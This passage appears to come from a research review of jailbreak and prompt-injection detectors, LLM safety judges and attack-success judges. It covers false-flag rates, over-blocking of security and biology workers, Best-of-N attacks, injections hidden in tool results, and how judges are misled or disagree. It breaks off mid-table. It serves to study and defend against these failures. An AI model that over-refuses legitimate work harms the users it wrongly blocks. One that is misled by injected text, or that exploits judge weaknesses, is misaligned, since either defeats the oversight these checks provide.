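The lowest false-positive rates are also somewhat uncertain because Min and colleagues ran the guardrails on encrypted text. The encrypted versions gave the same decision as the ordinary ones in 99.7% of cases. The remaining 0.3% is larger than the false-positive rate of either JBShield or GradSafe, so the ordinary versions could have flagged slightly more or fewer harmless prompts.

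Detectors that raise more false flags don't always catch more attacks. In the test by Chang and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation service raised the most false flags and caught the fewest attacks, probably because it looks for harmful content and many jailbreaks disguise theirs. GuardrailAgent caught far more attacks than any rival at a false-positive rate of 1.6%, though its developers ran the comparison. Llama Guard 4 may suit an operator who can tolerate only one false flag in a thousand.

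But most of the harmless prompts in that test were easy to classify. Chang and colleagues asked ChatGPT for legal and harmless prompts, and their examples include a request to explain renewable energy and a student's email asking for more time on homework. A rate of 0.1% on such prompts suggests that users like the student will rarely be flagged, but it is weak evidence of how often a hospital's security team would be.

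Delaunay's 50 hard questions are closer to that team's work, but they are too few to support his conclusion that models with at least four billion parameters don't over-block legitimate technical questions. No model of that size flagged any of the 50. His 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate, based on no flags in 125 harmless questions, runs from 0 to 2.9%, but the same method gives 0 to 7.1% for the 50 hard questions alone. A detector that wrongly flagged one hard question in 50 would have a 36% chance of flagging none in this test, and one that flagged one in 20 would have an 8% chance. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 hard questions with no false flags.

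The questions were also no more than 45 words long, so they don't show how the models would treat a ten-page incident report that quotes an attack.

### Security and biology work

Security workers have legitimate reasons to write most of what detectors look for. A hospital engineer might ask whether an old login page is vulnerable to a known attack and how to fix it. Similarly, a biology teacher might ask how laboratories store dangerous bacteria safely. IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?* warns that the stricter safeguards on models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could put security experts at a disadvantage. The article reports a podcast discussion among IBM staff and gives no figures for how often this happens.

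A laboratory's overall refusal rate can be low even when people in a small profession are refused often. Anthropic's rate of 0.05%, for example, is an average over all production traffic. If a service refuses 500 of every million requests, and 250 of those refusals fall on security workers who send only 1,000 of the million, it refuses a quarter of their requests while its overall rate is also 0.05%. A separate rate for each type of work would show this. None of the tests in this section gives one for biology, where the best-known example of a flagged harmless message is still Claude Fable 5's downgrade of the question "What is protein?".

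These tests also can't show whether some groups of users receive more false flags than others, because the prompts come with no record of who would send them. For instance, the tests can't show whether students receive more false flags than professionals, or whether people writing in a second language receive more than native speakers.

A person whose honest request is flagged can often continue by rephrasing it. But Shire and Kim point out that a block by a detector in front of the model is harsher than a refusal by the model itself. A blocked message never reaches the model, which might have recognised an innocent purpose from the rest of the conversation. A system that tracks accounts may also treat repeated rephrasing as suspicious, because attackers do the same.

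Users can still get simple work done when a flagged message is sent to a weaker model. The teacher will probably get an adequate answer about storing bacteria, but the fallback is less useful to the engineer if the task needs the stronger model's skill, as security work often does.

Verified access addresses false flags before they occur. The operator checks who the applicant is and what the work involves, then applies looser rules to that account. Looser rules make sense because if attackers are much rarer among vetted users, a larger share of the flags on them will be wrong. These rules may greatly increase what a user can do, as in OpenAI's exploit tests on GPT-6 Astra, but those tests don't measure how many real security workers the safeguards turn away. Verification also takes time, and an independent researcher may find it harder to prove a legitimate purpose than a bank's security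 department does. The operator also takes on the risk that attackers will use stolen logins.

Some operators let users appeal a flag, which a person then reviews. An appeal can restore an account or correct a recurring error, but it comes too late for an engineer who is responding to a break-in. Successful appeals also give the operator confirmed examples of false positives, but they undercount the total because many wrongly flagged users will give up or switch to another product.

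### How much blocking is acceptable?

Researchers and operators disagree about how many false flags are tolerable. Shire and Kim cite work by Jacob and colleagues, who argue that a prompt-injection detector needs a very low false-positive rate before anyone can use it, since harmless messages vastly outnumber attacks. The opposing case rests on the size of the harm. Let p be the probability that a message is an attack, M the cost of missing an attack and F the cost of a false flag. Blocking is worthwhile when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means when

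p > F / (F + M).

If a missed attack does 1,000 times as much harm as a false flag, the operator should block any message with more than about a 0.1% chance of being an attack. This policy would do more good than harm even if it denied answers to nearly 1,000 honest users for each attack it stopped. The ratio might be far higher when the attacker wants help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

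This argument assumes that blocking an attacker prevents the harm. Jeff Crume, an engineer at IBM, doubts that it always does, because some developers won't add guardrails to their models. IBM's article names GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as a capable model without guardrails. If only one blocked attacker in ten gives up and the rest succeed with another model, the benefit of blocking falls to a tenth of M and the threshold rises to about 1%.

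The 0.1% threshold also assumes that a false flag does little harm. Crume argues that AI models can help defenders find flaws before attackers use them, so wrongly blocking an engineer may leave a flaw unfixed for a real attacker to use. If this makes the average false flag ten times as harmful, the sensible threshold rises again, to about 9%. Both the share of attackers who give up and the harm of blocking a defender are hard to estimate, and changing these two assumptions is enough to move the threshold from 0.1% to 9%.

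The case for heavy blocking is therefore weaker for ordinary security questions than for the most dangerous biology. If a missed attack were a million times as bad as an ordinary false flag, the threshold would still be only about 0.01% after accounting for both objections. But applying such a threshold requires scores that are accurate probabilities, and Shire and Kim's detector gave near-certain scores to many harmless prompts. Even a perfectly accurate score wouldn't justify blocking "What is protein?", because anyone can find the answer in a school textbook.

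## Can a general-purpose model judge incoming messages reliably?

An operator can tell a live judge in plain words that a question about protein is harmless, or that the ending of a novel is secret. The judge needs no new training data, and the operator can change the rule the same day. But the verdict depends on how a general-purpose model interprets the operator's wording.

### From message to verdict

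For each message, software fills in a template with the operator's policy, sometimes worked examples, the conversation so far and the new message. The model replies with either one word or some reasoning followed by a verdict. The software then searches the reply for the verdict and turns it into a flag or a score. Because the message and the policy share one prompt, the message can influence the model's verdict, as Al Masoud and colleagues warn in their survey of judge security.

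A model judge may return no readable verdict. Fomin tried a prompt that asked Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering, and it gave no readable verdict on any attack because its replies reached their length limit first. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, got no usable verdict from Claude Sonnet 4.5 on more than 10% of one dataset because a content filter interfered. Both studies left these results out of their comparisons, but an operator has to either block each message or let it through. If the operator treats unreadable verdicts as "harmless", any attack that receives one will be missed.

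A judge also needs far more computation than a small classifier. Suppose a judge with eight billion parameters processes 1,000 tokens of instructions and a 30-token message. At two operations per parameter per token, that takes about 16 trillion operations before the judge generates any output. An encoder with 86 million parameters processes only the message and needs about 5 billion operations, roughly 3,000 times fewer. Software can store and reuse the work on the fixed instructions, which reduces the difference, but each token of reasoning the judge generates requires another pass through the model.

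### The GovTech Singapore study

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, runs a live judge in front of public-service chatbots. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, Le, Goh and Tang (2026) describe the judge's design and test it with seven general-purpose models.

The 770 harmless messages were selected by hand from the chatbots' real traffic and deliberately include some that look like attacks. In one, a user tells the bot to ignore all but the first of the earlier prompts, then asks whether he can claim for a taxi to work. The 159 attacks came from an automated procedure in which GPT-4o wrote and refined attempts against the chatbots.

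The judge's prompt instructs the model to set aside any fictional, academic or historical framing and identify the underlying request. The model assigns the request to a category, such as an ordinary work instruction, a factual overview or a detailed method for causing harm, and rates the possible harm. It then criticises its own draft before giving a final verdict with high, medium or low confidence. Software converts the verdict and confidence level into one of six scores, from 0 for a high-confidence "harmless" to 1 for a high-confidence "attack". Some false positives follow from the rules, which count a request to explain how phishing works as an attack, but not a request to explain how to identify phishing emails. The judge would therefore flag a student who asked how phishing works out of curiosity.

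Le and colleagues report precision and detection rates at a threshold of 0.5. The error counts in the table are calculated from these rates. The first seven rows cover judges and the other four cover trained classifiers.

| Detector | Harmless messages flagged | Attacks missed | Seconds per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29 (3.8%) | 30 (18.9%) | 1.44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 30 (3.9%) | 21 (13.2%) | 1.52 |
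| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42 (5.5%) | 16 (10.1%) | 1.85 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37 (4.8%) | 13 (8.2%) | 2.02 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 (1.9%) | 27 (17.0%) | 2.67 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 (0.4%) | 34 (21.4%) | 4.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 (3.6%) | 17 (10.7%) | 5.88 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 15 (1.9%) | 42 (26.4%) | 0.53 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | 74 (9.6%) | 73 (45.9%) | 1.00 |
| Prompt Guard | 37 (4.8%) | 134 (84.3%) | 0.04 |
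| ProtectAI | 133 (17.3%) | 96 (60.4%) | 0.04 |

The fairest comparison between a judge and a trained guardrail is GPT-5 mini against gpt-oss-safeguard, because each flagged 15 harmless messages. GPT-5 mini missed 27 attacks, compared with 42 for gpt-oss-safeguard, but took five times as long. The detectors ran on different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable. Le and colleagues give no price per message.

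GovTech chose Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite for live use because it responds quickly and has a fairly good F1. If one message in a thousand were an attack, about 2% of the messages it flagged would be attacks, compared with about 17% for GPT-5.1. Precision in live use may be higher, because the harmless messages in the test were harder to classify than average. The GPT-5.1 figure is also uncertain because the model made only three false flags in 770 messages, so its actual false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.1%.

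The study also claims that the judges beat Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, but that result looks like a mistake. The published figures imply that Amazon's detector flagged 767 of the 770 harmless messages and only 59 of the 159 attacks. Reversing its verdicts would give three harmless messages flagged and 100 attacks caught, so somebody may have swapped the labels.

Some of the attack labels are debatable too. One printed attack asks how a community can organise in response to government policies and gather support for its message. GovTech's standard would count a judge that let this through as wrong, though many other standards would allow the message. The attacks were also aimed at the chatbots rather than the judges, so the miss rates don't cover an attacker who adapts to the judge.

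GovTech's prompt gave a higher F1 than the one in OpenAI's Guardrails library with every model tested. OpenAI's prompt asks for a verdict and a confidence score straight away, and Le and colleagues credit the improvement to the intermediate steps and self-criticism in GovTech's prompt. However, the prompts also contain different rules, and GovTech's match the way its staff labelled the data. Le and colleagues describe no separate data for developing the prompt, so the team may have refined its wording on the same messages it used for scoring. Switching on the models' built-in reasoning alongside GovTech's prompt lowered F1 in every case.

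### Combining several judges

Le and colleagues also combined judges by taking a weighted average of their scores:

S = w<sub>1</sub>s<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>s<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>N</sub>s<sub>N</sub>,

where s<sub>i</sub> is the score from judge i and the weights w<sub>i</sub> add up to 1. They chose and tested the weights and the threshold by cross-validation in five parts.

Only four of the ten pairs of models had a higher F1 than the better of their two members. Two of the ten groups of three improved on their best pair, and all five groups of four did worse than their best group of three. The highest F1 was 0.901, for GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 together, against 0.880 for GPT-5.1 alone. On 929 messages, that difference is perhaps half a dozen errors. It probably also overstates the benefit a little, because this group was the best of 25 combinations.

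The judges can run at the same time, but the operator has to wait for the slowest, which in this group takes almost six seconds. Le and colleagues suggest using GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini together to label stored messages, where nobody is waiting for the result.

### One model, four prompts

Fomin tested four differently worded judge prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, running each on the same 10,054 messages from three collections of indirect injections and three harmless collections. The table compares them with his activation probe on the same model. The probe had not been trained on the dataset it was scoring.

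| Detector | Indirect injections caught | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Prompt that names indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Prompt with three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Prompt that casts the model as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |
| Activation probe | 68.2% | 3.4% |

Llama looks unable to recognise injections in the first row and excellent at it from the detection rate in the fourth, but either result is misleading on its own. The security-analyst prompt is unusable in practice, because an assistant that reads email would lose almost all of its messages. The prompt flagged 40.6% of the harmless messages from OpenOrca, a set of ordinary instructions, and 91.1% of the harmless emails from BIPIA.

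The judge answers only yes or no, so each prompt gives a single pair of error rates, with no useful threshold to adjust. An operator who wants fewer false flags has to rewrite the prompt, and the effect of a rewrite is hard to predict. Naming indirect injection in the prompt more than doubled detection and reduced false flags, so it made the judge better at distinguishing attacks from harmless messages. Telling the model to act as an analyst mostly made it flag more messages of both kinds.

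The operator could get detection and false-alarm rates between those of the two prompts by choosing at random which prompt to use for each message. If a quarter of messages went to the analyst prompt and the rest to the prompt with examples, the judge would catch about 58% of injections and flag about 7% of harmless messages. Both rates are worse than the probe's.

There are better ways to get an adjustable score. GovTech's six confidence scores allow five useful thresholds. With an open model such as Llama, a developer can read the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as its next word and use

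s = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

Fomin had this access but used only the written answers, so his comparison may understate what the judge could do. Llama-3.1-8B is also a small model from 2024, and stronger models may be less sensitive to the prompt.

### New facts and unfamiliar policies

The main argument for a live judge is that an operator can give it new information and new rules. Alloula and colleagues tested both on 13 judges, ten of them general-purpose models and three trained for safety work. The judges classified requests as harmful or harmless rather than detecting attacks, but a live judge also has to apply a written policy.

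For the first test, people wrote 194 English prompts about slang and events from after July 2024, close to when many of the judges' training data ends. Adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 by 0.06, or about 10%. OpenAI's gpt-oss gained 0.09, while Alibaba's Qwen3 got slightly worse. Explanations taken from other prompts had little effect, so the gain didn't come just from adding text. An operator could use a glossary to keep a judge up to date on new slang, at least for words missing from its training data.

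Explanations of local terms didn't consistently help the judges on 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. Most of the judges could probably interpret the terms without them. The explanations changed verdicts more often on prompts with rare words, which fits the idea that a judge relies on new information mainly when it has little prior knowledge.

The judges were much worse at following new rules. The standard policy covered five sensitive subjects and treated neutral information as safe for all of them except child sexual abuse, where all content counted as unsafe. One altered policy made every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made any mention of the five subjects unsafe, including a request for self-harm support services. These changes should have altered more than 15% of the verdicts on the multilingual prompts, but the judges altered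 only about 5% on average. Deleting the policy changed accuracy by at most about two percentage points. A judge's verdicts can therefore match a company's policy well even when the judge hardly uses it, because the policy resembles what the model learned in training.

A rule about ball sports gave a very different result. When only ball sports counted as unsafe, most judges labelled over 95% of a set of 240 sports and non-sports texts correctly. The failures came when the new rule conflicted with the usual ones. The Claude models and Cohere's small Tiny Aya misjudged 15–45% of prompts that were actually harmful but contained no sport, and so were safe under the rule. A judge would probably follow the bookshop's ban on revealing endings, which is more like the sports rule. Mistakes are more likely at a sexual-health clinic that wants to allow explicit questions, because that conflicts with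 the usual rules.

Replacing "safe" and "unsafe" with "category 1" and "category 2" more than doubled the number of verdicts that changed with the policy. Since the definitions stayed the same, this suggests that the models' safety training was keeping them from following the altered policies. But the new labels didn't reliably improve accuracy. Under the first altered policy, they raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe items) on the multilingual prompts from 57.5% to 68.1%. Under the second, they lowered it on the answers to those prompts from 68.4% to 49.4%, about the same as guessing.

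Alloula and colleagues told the judges to answer without explaining. A judge that works through the policy step by step, as GovTech's does, might follow unusual rules better, but this experiment doesn't test that.

### The same policy in different words

A judge should give the same verdicts under two policies that mean the same thing. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested this with judges that labelled records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Incoming messages are usually shorter than these records, so rewording a policy may have a larger or smaller effect on a judge that screens messages.

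A language model rewrote the policy by changing the sentence structure, substituting words of equal force, or moving the exceptions to the front. Three people then had to agree that each rewrite preserved the meaning on six points, including its scope and how strongly it forbade things. The researchers also ran the original prompt three times, because a judge can change its verdict even when nothing in the prompt changes. They subtracted this background rate:

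excess flips = share of verdicts that change after a rewrite − share that change on a rerun.

The table's results are in per cent. The last column shows the change from a strict policy to a lenient one, which should matter.

| Judge | Changed on a rerun | Excess, all equivalent rewrites | Excess, exceptions moved | Changed, strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 61.5 |
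| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 9.1 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 7.6 | 6.6 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 59.0 |

In Weng and colleagues' tests, the lenient policy changed 32–71% of verdicts, almost all of them from unsafe to safe. The largest excess from any one kind of equivalent rewrite was 10.4%, for Gemini 3 Flash after changes to the sentence structure. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes with comparable strength. The effect of equivalent rewrites still matters, because an operator might tidy up a policy document without expecting any verdict to change.

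Subtracting the background rate isolates the effect of wording, but it can make an erratic judge look stable. Both kinds of instability affect users, since either can cause a message to be blocked on one attempt and allowed on the next. Without the subtraction, GPT-5.4 mini, which has the best overall score in the study, changed about 7.9% of its verdicts after equivalent rewrites, and Claude Haiku changed about 4.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, changed its verdicts no more often after rewording than on reruns, but it still changed 6.3% of them on reruns.

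Stability also differs from accuracy. In one of the study's examples of a failure, an agent correctly refused an illegal request. The judge called the refusal unsafe under the original policy but safe under a version that moved the exceptions, so the rewrite seems to have corrected the verdict. Overall accuracy can also stay the same while individual verdicts change. Rewording the prompt barely changed the accuracy of most judges tested by Alloula and colleagues, but that could happen if about as many verdicts went from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

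The strong response to the lenient policy seems to contradict the finding that judges ignore new rules, but the kind of change may explain the difference. Weng and colleagues changed how much risk was acceptable, and half of their main sample from that collection were borderline cases, on which strict and lenient human labels disagree. Alloula and colleagues reversed the rules for whole subjects that models learn to treat as dangerous. An operator may therefore find it easier to make a judge stricter or more lenient than to change what it treats as harmful.

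### Using the guarded model as its own judge

A company that already runs a capable model may want to use the same model as the judge, but an attack that misleads the model as an assistant may also mislead it as a judge. Suppose the assistant complies with 10% of attacks and the judge misses 10%. If the two failures are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If they happen on exactly the same attacks, 10% get past both and the judge adds no protection.

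Fomin's results suggest that when a model acts as a judge, its answers can leave out information it has already computed. Across his full collection of attacks, Llama-3.1-8B with the basic prompt caught 7.1% of indirect injections and 21.5% of injections in tool results, while flagging 4.4% of harmless messages. The probe on the same model, at a stricter threshold than usual, caught 53.1% of indirect injections and 91.5% of those in tool results, while flagging 3.7% of harmless messages. The judge was better at direct harmful requests, catching 85.8% compared with the probe's 64.7%. Part of the probe's advantage comes from training on labelled attacks, which the judge didn't have. The comparison also doesn't show whether the injections the judge missed would have worked on Llama as an assistant.

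How well a model resists attacks doesn't reliably indicate how well it judges messages. Alloula and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b behaved safely itself but was poor at judging the prompts about new slang and events, while Llama 70B showed the opposite pattern on another dataset. These are overall scores, so a model could still fail in both roles on the same messages.

Choosing a different model as the judge should help if models make different mistakes, but the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Weng and colleagues looked at which verdicts changed after a case was rewritten. For every pair of judges, less than 20% of the cases that changed for either judge changed for both. But GovTech gained little from combining judges, which would be surprising if their errors on attacks were largely independent.

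An operator can test its own pairing of judge and assistant more directly by running the proposed judge on attacks that succeeded against the assistant and on attacks that failed. A much higher miss rate on the successful attacks would mean that the judge shares the assistant's weaknesses.

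## How often do judges err about whether an attack succeeded?

A success judge usually decides which answers count as successful attacks, so its errors affect any comparison of defences, such as a finding that a guardrail cut the attack success rate from 60% to 5%. These judges also influence training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), for example, used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini both to clean its training data and to calculate every success rate. If GPT-4o-mini misses one kind of harmful answer, such answers can stay in the training data, and the success rates won't reveal the problem because they rely on the same judge.

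### What counts as a success

Early jailbreak studies often counted an attack as successful if the answer did not begin with a refusal phrase. This check takes little compute but is inaccurate, because an answer can avoid refusing and still contain nothing useful. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared a keyword judge with a 2023 version of GPT-4 on 100 answers labelled by three experts. The published error rates imply that the experts counted 38 successes, GPT-4 counted 36 and the keyword judge counted 66.

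*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six newer methods. The HarmBench classifier is a language model trained to judge whether an answer carries out a given harmful request. JailbreakBench uses a single verdict from a general-purpose model. StrongREJECT first checks for a refusal, then rates how specific and convincing the answer is. JADES divides the request into weighted questions and scores the answer to each.

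Suppose a customer tries to learn how the bookshop's detective novel ends. JADES might split the request into who the murderer is, how the crime happened and why. If these had weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, an answer that revealed only the motive would score at most 0.2, below the 0.25 threshold for a partial success. JailbreakRadar, another of the six methods, accepts any relevant answer that adds some of the requested information, so it would probably count the same answer as a success.

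Judges also differ on whether harmful information has to be correct for an attack to count as a success. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) break each answer into steps and check whether the steps would work. Many answers that other judges count as successes fail this check. This stricter definition suits an operator worried about real weapons, but one who wants to know how often its model breaks the rules also needs to count the answers that fail the check.

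### A Coin Flip for Safety

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) concluded in *A Coin Flip for Safety* that judges do only slightly better than chance when they score the results of attacks. They picked 100 harmful requests at random from the 400 in HarmBench's test set and used them to attack four open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They compared five attack methods, including making the harmful request directly and Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request.

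People rated 6,642 answers from 1 (an outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted any answer rated 3 or higher as harmful, even if its information was wrong. The researchers rated 2,370 of the answers themselves and hired labellers to rate the other 4,272. They checked 90 of the labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the decisions about whether an answer was harmful.

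They then tested four judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. The main comparison used 2,746 answers. Half were harmful for each pairing of attack and model, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged as few as 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to direct requests, and about 58% of the larger Gemma's. The average accuracy across judges is 57% in the paper's text but 53% in a caption.

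A different threshold would not have helped much, because JailJudge's AUC on Llama-3.1-8B's answers was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack. At 0.48, the judge ranked harmless answers above harmful ones slightly more often than the reverse.

Schwinn and colleagues also tested whether agreement among judges is a sign that they are right. If p is the share of judges that call an answer harmful, their agreement score is

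S = 1 + p log<sub>2</sub> p + (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p).

With four judges, the agreement score S is 1 when all of them agree, 0.19 when they split three to one and 0 when they split evenly. On several of the 100 requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were mostly wrong, so a majority vote would not have corrected their errors.

The judges seem to fail on the same answers. One judge was right 54% of the time overall, but only 17% of the time when the other three were all wrong. If their errors were independent, the figure would have stayed near 54%. Developers can test new judges on JudgeStressTest, a published set of 971 answers that at most one of the four judges classified correctly. Some of these answers may be included because the human label was wrong, which would make all four judges appear to fail together.

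The researchers also published ReliableBench, which contains the 41 requests that the judges scored most accurately. Average accuracy on these was 70%. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the requests using the same judges' results. ReliableBench also omits the 59 requests that were harder to judge, so an attack that works mainly on those would look weaker than it is.

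### Best-of-N and false successes

Judge errors changed the ranking of the attacks. On the smallest model, Gemma-3-1B, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision.

When an attack makes many attempts, the judge has many chances to wrongly count one as a success. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a statistical study of Best-of-N attacks, found that almost all the successes one judge counted on the study's 20 hardest prompts were false. That judge wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the answers to these prompts. If its errors were independent, that rate would give a 76% chance of at least one false success in 100 attempts. A study that stopped at the first flagged answer would then report that the attack had succeeded on most of these prompts.

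The correction may, however, lower Best-of-N's success rate too much. Precision is the chance that a flagged answer is really harmful, but the reported success rate counts requests with at least one flagged answer. If precision were 20% and the errors independent, a request with one flagged answer would have a 20% chance of being a real success, and a request with five would have a 67% chance. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request. The size of the correction, and perhaps Best-of-N's last place, therefore depends on how many flagged answers the attack collects before it stops.

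### Why the headline is too broad

Schwinn and colleagues had humans label only the answers that a trained version of StrongREJECT had already classified as harmful, with a score above 0.5, because labelling thousands of obvious refusals would have used up their budget. The results for the other judges therefore don't reflect how well they recognise the easy cases.

Measuring a judge's accuracy only on answers that another judge flagged can make a good judge look almost useless. Suppose an attack produces 10,000 answers and StrongREJECT flags 1,000 of them. A second judge that is right about 55% of the flagged answers and 99% of the rest is close to chance on the flagged answers, but its overall accuracy is 94.6%.

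The design also can't give an overall false-negative rate, because humans never reviewed the harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed. Nobody knows how many there were or how often the four judges would have flagged them.

The paper reports that 1,437 of the labelled answers (78%) were harmful and 5,205 (22%) were harmless. The percentages appear to have been swapped, because 1,437 is 22% of the total. It also reports fewer answers at each higher level of harm, which fits the counts but not the percentages. If the counts are right, only about one in five of the answers that StrongREJECT flagged was harmful. Many of the answers came from the most persistent attacks, so the rate would differ with another mix of attacks.

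All four judges date from 2024. The HarmBench classifier, for instance, is built on Llama 2. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) found that the same classifier correctly judged 90.1% of a more ordinary set of 596 human-labelled answers. Those answers probably favour it, because they come from the set that HarmBench's developers used to validate it. The gap between 90% and roughly 50% shows how much a judge's accuracy depends on which answers it receives.

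The preselected set still resembles one real situation, an attack that continues until a judge flags an answer, which also selects the answers most likely to mislead judges. Success rates from such attacks deserve the most suspicion.

### Correcting a success rate

If a judge's error rates are known, an analyst can estimate the true success rate from the reported one. Write s for the true rate, d for the judge's detection rate and f for its false-positive rate. The judge counts a share d of the real successes and a share f of the failures, so the reported rate is

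q = ds + f(1 − s).

Solving for s gives

s = (q − f) / (d − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains, and medical researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose a judge labels 40% of attacks as successful, and that it correctly labels 90% of successes but mislabels 30% of failures as successes. The true success rate is then (0.40 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 16.7%.

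In 1,000 attacks, that means about 167 real successes, of which the judge finds 150. It also wrongly counts 250 of the 833 failures as successes. Its precision is therefore 150 out of 400, or 37.5%, and multiplying the reported rate of 40% by this precision gives 15%. This shortcut removes the false successes but leaves out the 17 real successes that the judge missed.

Gao and Schwinn and colleagues both recommend the shortcut, which is accurate when a judge misses few successes but useless when it misses many. Gao's results include both cases. People counted about 45% of the 596 answers as successes. The table shows what each judge would have reported for the same answers, calculated from the published precision and detection rates. The three prompted judges are small models from 2024, and Gao did not tune their prompts.

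| Judge | Detection rate | Precision | Reported success rate | Rate times precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 83.5% | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 81.0% | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 94.0% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 88.9% | 3% | 3% |

Multiplying the classifier's reported rate by its precision gives almost the true rate. Qwen2.5-7B has the highest precision of the four, but its reported rate is less than a fifth of the true one, and multiplying by precision makes the estimate slightly worse. Gao notes that this correction can't make up for a low detection rate.

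The full formula also works only if d is greater than f, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes, and it magnifies small errors when the two are close. In the example above, the corrected success rate would be 23% if the false-positive rate were 25%, but 9% if it were 35%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that the variance of the estimate grows in proportion to 1/(d − f)<sup>2</sup> and that the corrected rate can have a larger average error than the raw one. Correcting the results of a judge as close to chance as those in the coin-flip study would produce mostly noise.

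*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for customer-service agents that handle transactions, points out that a reported attack success rate of zero is not evidence of the true rate unless people have independently labelled some of the cases. The judge may have found no successes because there were none, or because it can't recognise them.

### Does the ranking survive?

Someone who is choosing between two defences may need only to know which is better. If the judge has the same error rates for both, the difference between the reported rates is

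q<sub>1</sub> − q<sub>2</sub> = (d − f)(s<sub>1</sub> − s<sub>2</sub>).

The measured success rates are then in the right order, but the gap between them is smaller than the true gap. If a judge detects 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 30% of failed ones as successes, a defence that cuts the true success rate from 50% to 10% appears to cut it from 60% to 36%.

Some studies have found that rankings change little when the judge is replaced. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) scored 79 models with a keyword judge and with GPT-4o-mini. The two judges gave different success rates but ranked the models similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.87 (1 means identical rankings). In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a person labelled 250 answers from four versions of an attack and agreed with the judge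 on 80% of them. Replacing the judge's labels with the person's did not reverse the main ordering of the attack conditions.

The order of models can change when a judge's error rates differ between them. *MultiBreak* (2026), a test of attacks spread over several messages, compared Llama Guard's verdicts with human labels for five attacked models. The verdicts matched the labels on 93% of Llama 3.1-8B's answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83. They matched on 79% of Qwen3-8B's answers, but kappa was only 0.12, so most of that agreement would be expected by chance. Two other judges differed by about 30% in the success rates they gave for Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. An analyst would therefore need separate human labels and corrections for each model.

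The direction of judges' errors varies between studies. GPT-4o-mini under-reported harm in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, whereas the judge in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) labelled many refusals as compliance. In two audits for *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a study of attacks on agents, auditors checked equal numbers of judged successes and judged failures. They agreed with 94% of verdicts in one audit and 98% in the other. All the errors they found were attacks wrongly judged successful, so about 12% and 4% of the judged successes were wrong.

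### The Missing Compliance Class

Small open models are popular judges because researchers can run them for free on one machine and get the same verdict every time. Bin Safi (2026) found in *The Missing Compliance Class* that several of them almost never report a successful attack, even when they agree with a stronger judge on most answers.

Bin Safi combined 100 harmful requests with nine published types of attack and collected 900 answers from each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Eight judges then sorted every answer into one of four categories:

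- **Refuse:** the model declines and gives no harmful content.
- **Evasive:** the model doesn't refuse, but gives no usable harmful details.
- **Comply:** the model gives the harmful information in a specific and usable form.
- **Gibberish:** the answer is incoherent.

The table shows the percentage of answers that each judge labelled as compliance (the usual attack success rate) and the percentage that it did not label as refusals.

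| Judge | Compliance, Qwen2.5 | Compliance, Gemma | Not refused, Qwen2.5 | Not refused, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
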